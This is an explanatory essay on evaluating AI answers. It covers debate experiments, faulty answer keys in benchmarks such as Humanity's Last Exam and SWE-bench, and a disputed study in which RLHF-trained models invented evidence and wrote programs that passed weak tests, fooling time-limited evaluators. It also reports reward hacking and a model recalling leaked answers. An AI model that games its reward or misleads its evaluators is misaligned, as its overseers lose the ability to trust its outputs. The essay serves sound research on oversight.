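Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultations. No group answered without help, but judges stated their odds before each debate began, and in 91 percent of debates these were within five points of even. Without help, they would have done little better than chance. In consultations where the adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40 percent of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultations. GPT-4 was then poor at arguing for wrong answers, and judges accepted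 them only 13 percent of the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested human judges with and without AI help in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judges were right 60 percent of the time with only the question and the two answers, 78 percent with one AI adviser and 88 percent with an AI debate. The researchers had screened the judges for agreement with one another and for the quality of their explanations. They deliberately did not screen them against the gold answers, because that would have selected judges by the accuracy the study was measuring.

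Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI systems were, using language models as judges. They generated up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model found most convincing. Judges became less accurate as a lone adviser grew more persuasive, but more accurate as two opposing debaters did, because arguments for the true answer improved more than arguments for the false one. Fine-tuning on immediate approval resembles the lone-adviser setup, since it rewards whatever convinces the rater and no opponent argues the other side.

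These judges started with no opinion about the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. People who judge a chatbot's answers often already have opinions, and the evidence may be harder to verify. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. It arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Both studies asked the same people for their judgments before and after the debate.

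| Study | Unaided, then with debate | Unaided, then with one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | not measured, 84% | not measured, 74% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI experts | 60%, 88% | 60%, 78% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3%, 57.6% | 51.3%, 48.8% |

Debate beat a single adviser in all four comparisons, but its benefit was much smaller for real-world claims than for the stories. In the newest result, the percentages fit a group of 92 judges, so the final 57.6 percent has a standard error of about 5 points and is not clearly better than a coin flip. Answering again at random could also account for up to 9 of the 16 points gained, because a group that starts below 50 percent on two-option questions will drift upwards if some of its members do this. The judges with one adviser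 started at about 50 percent, so random answers would not have raised their score.

Carro and colleagues also had small groups of people discuss the debate they had read. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63 percent before and 62 percent after. Debate did not reliably help AI judges either. When the judges were not instructed to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

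### Audits of the answer keys

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes three faults in exam questions. The question can be ambiguous while the key allows only one reading, the key can be wrong, or an automatic grader can reject a right answer for its format, such as "4.00" instead of "4". Audits since 2025 have found many such faults in exams written or checked by specialists.

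*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 2,500 questions at the edge of specialist knowledge. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used its own software and outside specialists to review the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. According to Ríos's summary in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), published research contradicted about 30 percent of the gold answers and supported about 50 percent, and the other 20 percent depended on interpretation. The exam's makers ran their own check and put the error rate at 18 percent, or 25 percent under a different rule for counting dissenting experts. Zhai, Wang and colleagues have since reviewed and revised the exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026).

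One cause of the wrong answers was hasty review. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers spent only a few minutes per question and did not have to check the answer in full. Another cause was that the organisers wanted questions that the leading models would fail. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong gold answers, and models match the key on 80 percent of the sound questions and none of the flawed ones. If the organisers keep only the questions the models fail, 190 sound questions and all 50 flawed ones remain. This selection alone raises the error rate from 5 to 21 percent.

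FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems, written and vetted by experts, that typically take a researcher hours to solve. In May 2026 its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the corrected edition of 12 June addressed errors in 42 percent of them, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). A breakdown on systems-analysis.ru counts 135 corrected and 12 removed problems out of the original 350. The corrections covered the problems' wording and grading, so 42 percent is not the share of gold answers that were wrong.

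SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems in which a model must repair a fault in real software. A repair counts as correct if it passes all of a problem's hidden tests, which take the place of a written gold answer. Three software engineers independently reviewed every problem before the set came out in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the problems. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent) had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests required a detail missing from the description, such as the name of a new function. In 18.8 percent, they checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

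OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, rather than a random sample. Problems whose tests reject correct repairs were bound to be over-represented, because such tests make any model fail. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate for the whole set would be 82 out of 500, or about 16 percent. OpenAI did not audit those, so 16 percent is a minimum for the whole set and 59.4 percent is almost certainly too high.

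The choice of sample also hid the opposite fault, tests so lax that an incomplete repair passes. Models appear to solve these problems, so the problems never come up for review. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended, and found such tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Engineers found lax tests in 9.4 percent of tasks, while the AI-assisted review found them in 4.1 percent.

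Gold answers can also leak. In the SWE-bench Verified audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the problem did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes. An AI judge whose training data included an exam may likewise reproduce the answer key, including its mistakes, instead of evaluating the answers.

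### What wrong gold answers do to a score

Suppose an evaluator accepts or rejects 1,000 answers and matches the gold label 850 times, but 100 of the gold labels are wrong. The measured accuracy is 85 percent, but the true accuracy depends on how many of the wrong labels the evaluator matched.

Let m be the measured accuracy, e the error rate in the gold labels, and s the share of the wrong labels that the evaluator repeats. With only two possible labels, every repeated mistake counts as a success and every correct verdict on a mislabelled answer counts as a failure. The true accuracy is therefore

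m + e(1 − 2s).

| Wrong labels the evaluator repeats | Matches on the 900 sound labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 850 | 95% |
| 6 of 100 | 844 | 94% |
| 50 of 100 | 800 | 85% |
| 100 of 100 | 750 | 75% |

The second row assumes that the evaluator's errors are independent of the key's. The evaluator is then actually right about 94 percent of the time, and even a perfect evaluator would score only 90 percent. Independent errors in the key also make an aid to judgement look less useful. If debate raised true accuracy from 60 to 90 percent, measured accuracy would rise from 58 to 82 percent, so a 30-point gain would appear as 24 points.

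Shared errors are more troublesome because they can reverse a comparison. If one evaluator scores 85 percent against the key and never repeats its mistakes, while another scores 88 percent and repeats 80 of its 100 mistakes, the first is right 95 percent of the time and the second only 82 percent. A researcher who picked the higher score would choose the worse evaluator. This could easily happen if the key and the evaluator rely on the same textbook simplification.

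Michael and colleagues had a similar problem. They told judges to choose the answer that the question writer had marked as correct, so on a faulty question the judge had to guess what the writer had been thinking. From the debaters' feedback, the researchers estimated that a perfect judge would match the answer key about 92.5 percent of the time. The judges matched it 84 percent of the time, only 8.5 points below that limit, but part of their score may reflect skill at predicting the writers' choices.

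Errors in the answer key distort the false positive rate most, because wrong answers are often a minority. If a key mislabels 10 percent of 800 right answers and 10 percent of 200 wrong ones, it marks 260 answers as wrong, 80 of which are right. A perfect evaluator accepts those 80 and appears to have a false positive rate of 80/260, or 31 percent, when the true rate is zero. A study that reports this rate therefore needs a much more accurate key than one that reports overall accuracy.

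### Questions with no answer to withhold

A withheld answer can stand in for reflective endorsement only where careful people would accept the correct answer once they understood it. The GPQA specialists who admitted their mistakes had no stake in how a chemical reaction turns out, and they gave up their own answers when they saw the reasoning.

Much of what people ask a chatbot is only partly factual. If a man asks whether to move his father into a care home, researchers could test evaluators on the costs and the medical facts. But two people who know all the facts may still disagree about how much weight to give the father's wish to stay in his own house, and neither would have a reason to defer to a gold answer. A score on the factual part measures how well evaluators check facts. A developer who uses it to vouch for their verdict on the whole reply must also assume that people who check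 facts well are good at judging whole replies.

What a question means may depend on who is asking. Michael and colleagues point out that the writer's intent can settle the meaning of an ambiguous exam question, but a user's question has to be read in light of the user's own situation, reasons and values. They worry that debaters could talk a judge into a framing of the question that leads to an answer against the judge's interests. An exam would not detect this, because its writer has already decided what each question means.

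## Fine-tuned models judged under a time limit and against untimed answers

Researchers can also use withheld answers to test whether fine-tuning makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge each answer, some from a model before fine-tuning and some from the same model afterward. They compared these verdicts with gold answers based on the work of people who had no time limit. Evaluators approved more of the fine-tuned model's answers, but hardly any more of its answers were correct. Critics who later read the code found faults in the training, so it is unclear whether ordinary RLHF would have the same effect.

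### The true, human and training rewards

A reward is a score for an answer. Wen and colleagues distinguish three of them:

- The true reward is what the developer really wants, which in this study is a correct answer. Establishing it usually takes experts with unlimited time, which costs too much for everyday training.
- The human reward is the verdict of one evaluator under time pressure, a form of immediate approval.
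- The training reward is the automatic score that fine-tuning actually raises. It imitates the human reward.

Fine-tuning can raise the training reward without raising the true reward. This is often easy to spot, as when a summarising model earns high automatic scores for barely readable text. Wen and colleagues suspected that a training reward learned from people would share people's weaknesses, so a model that exploited it would also fool human evaluators. The training did not use their evaluators' verdicts, so any rise in approval had to carry over from training on the automatic score.

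Wen and colleagues tested this on reading questions and on programming. For the reading questions, they first trained Llama-2-7B, a small model, to imitate 531 answers and arguments from the debate experiments of Michael and colleagues. They then fine-tuned it separately with two reward models. One was a general reward model trained on 38,716 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompts. The other was a task-specific reward model trained on the verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected about arguments over stories.

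For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers wrote a rule to stand in for one. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly judged a program by running it on simple examples, 2.4 on average. The rule therefore gave full reward to any program that passed the two easiest of the problem's tests. In the main study, the rule had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, higher than the 0.49 for the program's actual correctness (the true reward). Two evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other.

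### How untimed people set the gold answers

The reading questions come from *QuALITY*, the test used in the debate experiments. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired writers to read texts of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 4,000 words) and write questions with four options. Three other people, or five for questions reserved for testing, then read the whole text and answered each question. The gold answer was the majority choice, counting the writer's own. The researchers dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable, leaving 6,737 of the 7,620 questions.

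Pang and colleagues checked the result by giving each of 367 questions to three new untimed readers. Their majority answer matched the gold answer 93.5 percent of the time. Five other people had only 45 seconds with the text for each question, and most of them chose a wrong option on half of the questions.

The untimed readers took about 50 to 60 minutes to read a text and answer its 20 questions, or roughly three minutes per question. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators the same time per question, but the evaluators mainly lacked knowledge of the story. An untimed reader read the text once and used it for 20 answers, while an evaluator with a new text and three minutes could read only about a fifth of it at an ordinary pace.

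For programs, the gold label comes from tests. APPS, a set of 10,000 problems from programming websites, includes tests that run a program on a given input and check its output. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. They report an average of 34 tests per problem. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) report 21.2 in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* for the half of the problems meant for testing models, so the two groups presumably averaged over different sets of problems.

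Some APPS problems have only two tests, which a wrong program can pass by luck, especially if the only possible outputs are "yes" and "no". Hendrycks and colleagues examined 12 programs that had passed both tests on such problems and found that 8 were wrong. They put the false positive rate, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, below 1 percent. Their model had attempted 890 of these problems and solved only 4, so the tests had accepted 8 of 886 wrong programs. Because nearly all the programs were wrong, even this low rate meant that two-thirds of the accepted programs were wrong.

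Later work confirms that using too few tests is a weakness. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes many false positives in APPS, and reports that extra tests and stricter selection cut the rate in its own set of problems from 62 to 4 percent. In *OJBench* (2025), every model's score fell as the number of tests rose. The fine-tuned model in Wen and colleagues' study may therefore have been correct less often than its score suggests. On any problem with only two tests, the training reward and the true reward would be identical, so a program that exploited the first would also earn the second.

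### The evaluators' time and pay

Wen and colleagues started with 45 evaluators for the reading questions and 20 for the programs, then dismissed people who did badly or carelessly on ten practice items, including those who simply agreed with the model. That left 35 evaluators for the reading questions, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 students with Python experience for the programs. These evaluators were probably more careful than typical raters.

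For each reading question, an evaluator saw the text, two options and the model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. The options were the gold answer and the most tempting wrong one. Evaluators had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer, and none of them judged the same question twice.

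Evaluators gave their confidence that the model was right as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50 as approval, so "unsure" counted as disapproval. A correct verdict on a reading question earned $3 and any other response $1.50, whatever the stated confidence. For programs, the payment did depend on confidence:

| Stated confidence in the verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Average pay if right with probability p |
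|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 | 1 + 8p |
| 75% | $4 | $2 | 2 + 2p |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 | 2 |

Claiming certainty pays best whenever an evaluator's chance of being right is above one-sixth. An evaluator who guesses between "right" and "wrong" earns $5 on average by claiming certainty, compared with $3 for claiming 75 percent confidence and $2 for answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" and warn against reading the stated confidence as a probability.

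This limits what their confidence results can support. After fine-tuning, evaluators approved more incorrect reading answers with full confidence, but mostly approved incorrect programs with 75 percent confidence. Someone who was 75 percent sure earned $3.50 less on average by saying so, which suggests that some evaluators reported their doubt honestly even though it lowered their expected pay. The yes-or-no verdicts are easier to trust, because an evaluator always earned most on average by choosing the verdict they thought more likely to be right. But the scheme pushed people who would rather have abstained into approving or rejecting, which could raise the false positive rate both before and after fine-tuning.

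### How approval and errors changed

Each set-up used 250 questions. The table gives percentages before and after fine-tuning, and the last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Set-up | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Evaluators whose error rate rose | Evaluators' false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8 → 48.2% | 76% | 46.7 → 70.2% |
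| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9 → 58.5% | 71% | 41.0 → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3 → 45.7% | 90% | 29.6 → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of them. On the reading questions, an evaluator guessing at random would accept half of the wrong answers. Evaluators accepted slightly less than half before fine-tuning and well over half afterwards.

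Evaluators spent at least as much time judging the fine-tuned models. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions whether or not the model was fine-tuned, and averaged 558 seconds on the fine-tuned model's programs, compared with 540 without fine-tuning.

The false positive results are more reliable than the approval results. The false positive rates in the last column are each based on about 100 questions. With one verdict per answer, the standard error of a rise in that rate is about 7 points, so all three rises are unlikely to be due to chance. The standard error of a change in approval is about 5 points, so the gains of 6.0 and 9.4 points could be due to chance.

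### What the evaluators' false positive rate measures

The evaluators' false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that they accept as right:

false positive rate = wrong answers approved / all wrong answers.

The false positive rate can change much more than the share of approved answers that are wrong. In the invented example of 100 prompts, if the careful raters were always right, the false positive rate rose from 30 percent (15 of 50) to 45 percent (22 of 49), while the share of approved answers that were wrong rose only from 25 to 31 percent. A researcher studying how well evaluators catch mistakes needs the false positive rate, while a user deciding how far to trust an approved answer needs the share of approved answers that are wrong.

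Wen and colleagues measured the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can change which mistakes remain. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers before fine-tuning. Fifty contain obvious mistakes, which evaluators accept 20 percent of the time, and fifty contain subtle ones, which they accept 60 percent of the time. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept, is 40 percent. Fine-tuning then corrects 40 of the obvious mistakes and changes nothing else. Evaluators now accept 2 of the 10 remaining obvious mistakes and 30 of the 50 subtle ones, so the rate rises to 53 percent, although no wrong answer has become more convincing. On the 60 questions that the model got wrong both times, the rate is 53 percent before and after.

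The restriction works especially well for the reading questions. Each has only one wrong option, so when both versions are wrong, they give the same answer and can differ only in their arguments. Two wrong programs, by contrast, can contain quite different faults.

Errors in the gold answers also matter less here than they did for a single score. If the key is wrong about a question in the last column, both versions chose the correct option, and evaluators who accept it count as mistaken each time. This inflates the rate both before and after fine-tuning, so it is unlikely to explain a rise of 20 points.

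Evaluators who approve everything have a false positive rate of 100 percent, so the rate needs a companion: the share of right answers that they approve. Wen and colleagues do not report this figure in their main results, but their other figures are enough to estimate it. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, T the share of right answers that evaluators approve and F the share of wrong answers that they approve. The approval rate A and error rate E are then

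A = cT + (1 − c)F

E = c(1 − T) + (1 − c)F.

If c stays the same, subtracting and adding these equations gives

change in T = (change in A − change in E) / 2c

change in F = (change in A + change in E) / 2(1 − c).

About half of the reading answers and 35 percent of the programs were correct.

| Set-up | Change in approval of right answers | Change in approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +2 points | +17 points |
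| Reading, task-specific reward model | −10 points | +22 points |
| Programs | 0 points | +22 points |

The changes for wrong answers differ from those in the main table because they cover all wrong answers, including answers to questions the other version got right. Each figure has a sampling error of at least 6 points, so the 10-point fall may be due to chance. But nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers. If the model had simply learned to write better, or the evaluators had become more lenient, approval of right answers should have risen too.

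### What the evaluators missed

The reading model invented evidence both before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and some arguments switched from one option to the other. After fine-tuning, the arguments stuck to one option and the invented evidence looked relevant. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, which led the evaluator to approve it.

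Before fine-tuning, wrong programs usually failed an evaluator's first test, but afterwards they could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests. On one problem, the fine-tuned model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the APPS tests. The earlier version's program passed 58.3 percent of them, and the evaluator easily found its fault. The fine-tuned model also wrote more tangled code with fewer named parts, so evaluators had to rely on testing instead of reading.

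Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the true reward and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the imitation rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the training reward mattered and that not all fine-tuning would have had the same effect. The reading result is harder to interpret because the true reward depended only on the chosen option, so training did not encourage better arguments. The model's arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often answered "unsure", which counted as disapproval.

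### Faults in the training

Wen and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. They called their pipeline standard and contrasted it with studies that had deliberately prompted or trained models to deceive. At ICLR the following year, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the pipeline was unrealistic and had itself encouraged misleading answers. They had first run the published code to build on it.

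They reproduced the automatic part of the reading result with the general reward model: the training reward rose while true accuracy fell slightly. But their fine-tuned models gave the same letter about 98 percent of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The published model from before this stage of fine-tuning already answered B 88.5 percent of the time. If the two options appear in random order, a model that always answers B is right half the time, however convincing its arguments are. Wen and colleagues' reading model went from about 52 percent correct to about 50 percent, so its accuracy was close to chance both before and after fine-tuning.

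Chandna and colleagues traced this to the training code, which cut each story to at most 482 tokens, although the model could take 4,096 and the average story has about 5,000. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the model could only guess an answer and then argue for it.

The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. Chandna and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that the task-specific reward model could not learn to reward correct answers. When Pang and colleagues trained a model on the gold answers without the stories, it chose the right option out of four 43.3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so the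 wording of the options provides some information about which is correct. It provides much less than the story would, and probably less again when the only alternative is the most tempting wrong option.

Chandna and colleagues also write that the paper never mentions these choices. A table in its appendix does list the inputs to the reading model and the task-specific reward model, and the story is not among them. But the table does not mention the shortened stories in the code, and few readers would have inferred from it that the model was answering questions about stories it had mostly not seen.

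### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then trained a model with the general reward model again, this time giving both models the full story. Most of the stories were too long for Llama 2, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer and gave the reward model a more detailed prompt. True accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the training reward also rose.

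To isolate the effect of the stories, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that the full stories were what allowed the model to learn. However, the reward hacking, which they define as training reward rising while accuracy falls, also disappeared. This undercuts their claim that the missing full stories entirely explain the original reward hacking, since it stopped while the full stories were still missing. The new model or the new prompts must have contributed. They did not test these separately, explaining that each full-story run took eight processors about three days.

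Their definition of reward hacking also excludes cases where a model's training reward rises while its accuracy stays level. Such a model could still win more approval without becoming more correct, the result Wen and colleagues reported.

They did not retrain the programming model, but they found that the code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read. They would still be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

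### The reply

Wen's team replied that they had made the reward models flawed on purpose, to simulate poor supervision. They said they had not prompted or trained the model to deceive people, or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They withheld the story from the reward model because real raters cannot check a long text in a short time, and noted that judges in the debate experiments had not seen the whole story either. They defended shortening the stories by saying that popular training software commonly truncates text, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this, even if the leading laboratories have it.

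Many raters do judge answers without opening the sources, so the argument about poor supervision has some merit. But the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments could see which quotations were genuine, and in debates an opponent could challenge the argument. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes with the text. The reward model therefore had less information than the people whose judgments it was supposed to imitate.

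The argument about computing power is weaker. Raters' limited time is a reason to restrict the reward model's input, but it does not explain why most of the story should be withheld from the model writing the answer. A developer short of computing power could have used shorter texts, or dropped the questions that could not be answered from the shortened stories.

### What survives

Wen and colleagues trained their models in a flawed way, but their method of measuring the result is sound. Blind evaluators, independent gold answers and a comparison limited to shared mistakes would work equally well for a properly trained model. The evaluators' error rates also remain valid for the particular answers they judged. Although the evaluators had passed a screening test, had the text available and were paid to be right, they accepted about two-thirds of the fine-tuned reading model's wrong answers,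 which is a reason to be wary of three-minute ratings however the model became so persuasive.

It is unclear whether ordinary RLHF causes this. The reading-question results support only the narrower claim that fine-tuning can make a model's wrong answers more persuasive when the model cannot find the right answer and the reward cannot detect it. The programming result is stronger evidence, because most problem descriptions were complete and the reward's main flaw, too few tests, resembles the lax tests that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro. But the programming reward was a rule written to imitate evaluators and used no human ratings, and only ten people judged the programs.

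Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected model's remaining mistakes would be. They argue that a model probably has to exploit its reward model before it can mislead people, and theirs showed no sign of doing so. Still, accuracy and the false positive rate can rise together. Suppose evaluators accept 45 percent of wrong answers before fine-tuning and 70 percent afterwards. With accuracy rising from 49 to 72 percent, they would accept only slightly fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, about 20 instead of 23.

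Measuring this would take more questions than Wen and colleagues used, because a better model shares fewer mistakes with its earlier version. If the mistakes before and after fine-tuning were unrelated, both versions would get the same questions wrong about 14 percent of the time, and finding 100 shared mistakes would take about 700 questions. If the earlier version also got wrong every question that the fine-tuned model did, about 360 would be enough.

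Chandna and colleagues accept that training on ratings from a product's own users has produced misleading models in practice. They question only how much training on hired raters' ratings does the same.

The most closely related later evidence is *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which compares models before and after RLHF on satisfaction and on four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). After RLHF, more than 80 percent of answers received the top satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48 percent increase. All four kinds became more common on the Marketplace benchmark. These results fit the pattern Wen and colleagues described, but the four categories measure how answers are worded, not whether evaluators with a time limit accept more wrong ones.

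## The same rater asked twice

Most of the studies described so far asked each rater about an answer only once, which doesn't show whether the rater would give the same score again. If someone would score an answer 90 today and 30 next week, they may have no settled judgement for a more careful procedure to find. Researchers have looked for such instability by repeating questions, rewording them, changing their format and secretly swapping people's choices.

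### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues start from survey research. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers, apparently because they had no opinion to report. The psychologist Paul Slovic later argued that people often build a preference when someone asks for it, out of whatever considerations come to mind. From this work, Ghafouri and colleagues derive four types of rating:

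- The rater has no real attitude and answers only because the form requires it. Developers should exclude such ratings or give them little weight.
- The rater builds a preference on the spot. One person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps finding it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Such ratings carry some information, but they may not hold in another context.
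- The measurement is at fault, for instance because the rater misread the task. One person gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the user's words.
- The rater has a genuine preference, though it may still be unsettled, as when someone scored a reply agreeing with a political statement 63 and 85.

The researchers could rarely tell from the scores alone which type a rating belonged to. One rater scored an accurate explanation of whether people may bury a geocache, a hidden container that others hunt for, 89 one time and 15 the other. That rater may have had no view, misread the reply once or moved the slider carelessly. The researchers therefore relied heavily on the content, asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it.

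### One reply with several scores

The first dataset Ghafouri and colleagues used, PRISM, contains scores from 1 to 100 that people gave to chatbot replies during live conversations. They looked for pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored replies to nearly identical prompts. In 136 of 683 such pairs, or 20 percent, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the chatbot answered "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?"

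But similar prompts can receive different replies, which a sensible rater should score differently. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical replies, and in 44 of those the same model had written both. The paper doesn't report how many pairs with identical replies received similar scores, so readers can't calculate how often PRISM raters score the same reply similarly.

The paper also states that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56 percent of similar pairs. This figure appears to come from a much larger pool, since an appendix counts 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. According to *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), up to four models answered each opening prompt in PRISM, and the participant scored every answer. Pairing the answers within each conversation gives roughly 40,000 pairs, so most of the larger pool probably consists of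 different answers to the same prompt. PRISM was designed to collect differing scores for such answers.

The 44 pairs with the same prompt, reply and model are better evidence of instability. The researchers classified them as follows.

| Content of the exchange | Pairs | No real attitude | Built on the spot | Measurement fault | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
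| Facts | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethical or political values | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

The "no real attitude" column holds 25 of the 44 pairs, or 57 percent. The pairs were chosen because their scores conflicted, so the percentage does not estimate how many ratings overall lack a real attitude behind them, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. Three of the 25 may come from the person who scored the greeting three times, since three scores form three pairs.

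All 25 also concern pleasantries or facts. The paper argues that missing attitudes matter most for questions of value, yet it classified none of the value-laden pairs as missing attitudes. The link between content and type comes partly from the method, because the researchers used content to decide whether a preference was plausible.

Some of the 44 pairs may not be ordinary repeats. After the opening turn, PRISM participants compared two replies sampled from the same model, and two short replies could easily have been identical. The listed selection steps don't require a gap between the ratings or the same preceding conversation. Four of the nine PRISM examples the paper prints include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale, and some of those scores may be noncommittal answers.

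### The same request in other words

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests, which gave 673 cases in which one person had scored both requests in a pair. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of these cases, or 36 percent.

Four of the seven pairs differed in meaning. For example, one asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and its partner asked about teenagers aged 14 to 16. The researchers expected raters to find the first more harmful. Across these four pairs, raters gave clearly different scores in the expected direction about 106 times. Around 44 percent of the 240 supposed inconsistencies were therefore judgements that the researchers themselves considered reasonable. (The paper's main text defines the categories differently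 from its appendix, but only the appendix's definitions are compatible with a total of 240.)

The other three pairs, which the researchers considered equivalent, are a better test. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 comparisons, or 17 percent. Two of these pairs show different patterns:

- Both requests in one pair asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. The version that mentioned "ignoring alarms" averaged 80, and the version about maximising power output averaged 65. A shift in the average suggests that the wording influenced many raters in the same direction.
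- Both requests in another pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app. Their averages were almost equal, at 48 and 49, but 22 percent of raters changed their score by more than 30 points. These changes must have largely cancelled out, as random fluctuation would.

Nobody scored the same wording twice, so the data can't show how many of these changes would have happened without rewording. A single researcher also decided which requests were equivalent. One of the app requests specified "without exploiting them" and the other asked for "detailed steps", so a careful rater might reasonably score them differently.

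### Consistency and harsher verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of PluriHarms prompts, and that more consistent raters judged prompts more harmful. Their measure of inconsistency does not use repeated questions. For each rater and each harm theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the rater's scores.

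A low ratio means the rater scores prompts on the theme alike, while a ratio near 1 means the scores vary as much within the theme as across all prompts. But one theme can include both mild and serious requests, so a rater who carefully distinguishes between them will look less consistent than one who gives them all 95. The paper's statistical model supports this concern, since differences between themes account for about half the variance in the ratio and lasting differences between raters account for only about 11 percent.

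Another concern is that raters who score everything near 100 have little room to look inconsistent. Dividing by each rater's own overall variance partly corrects for this. The correction would be complete if these raters used a narrower part of the scale for all prompts, but not if their scores cluster near 100 only for harmful prompts.

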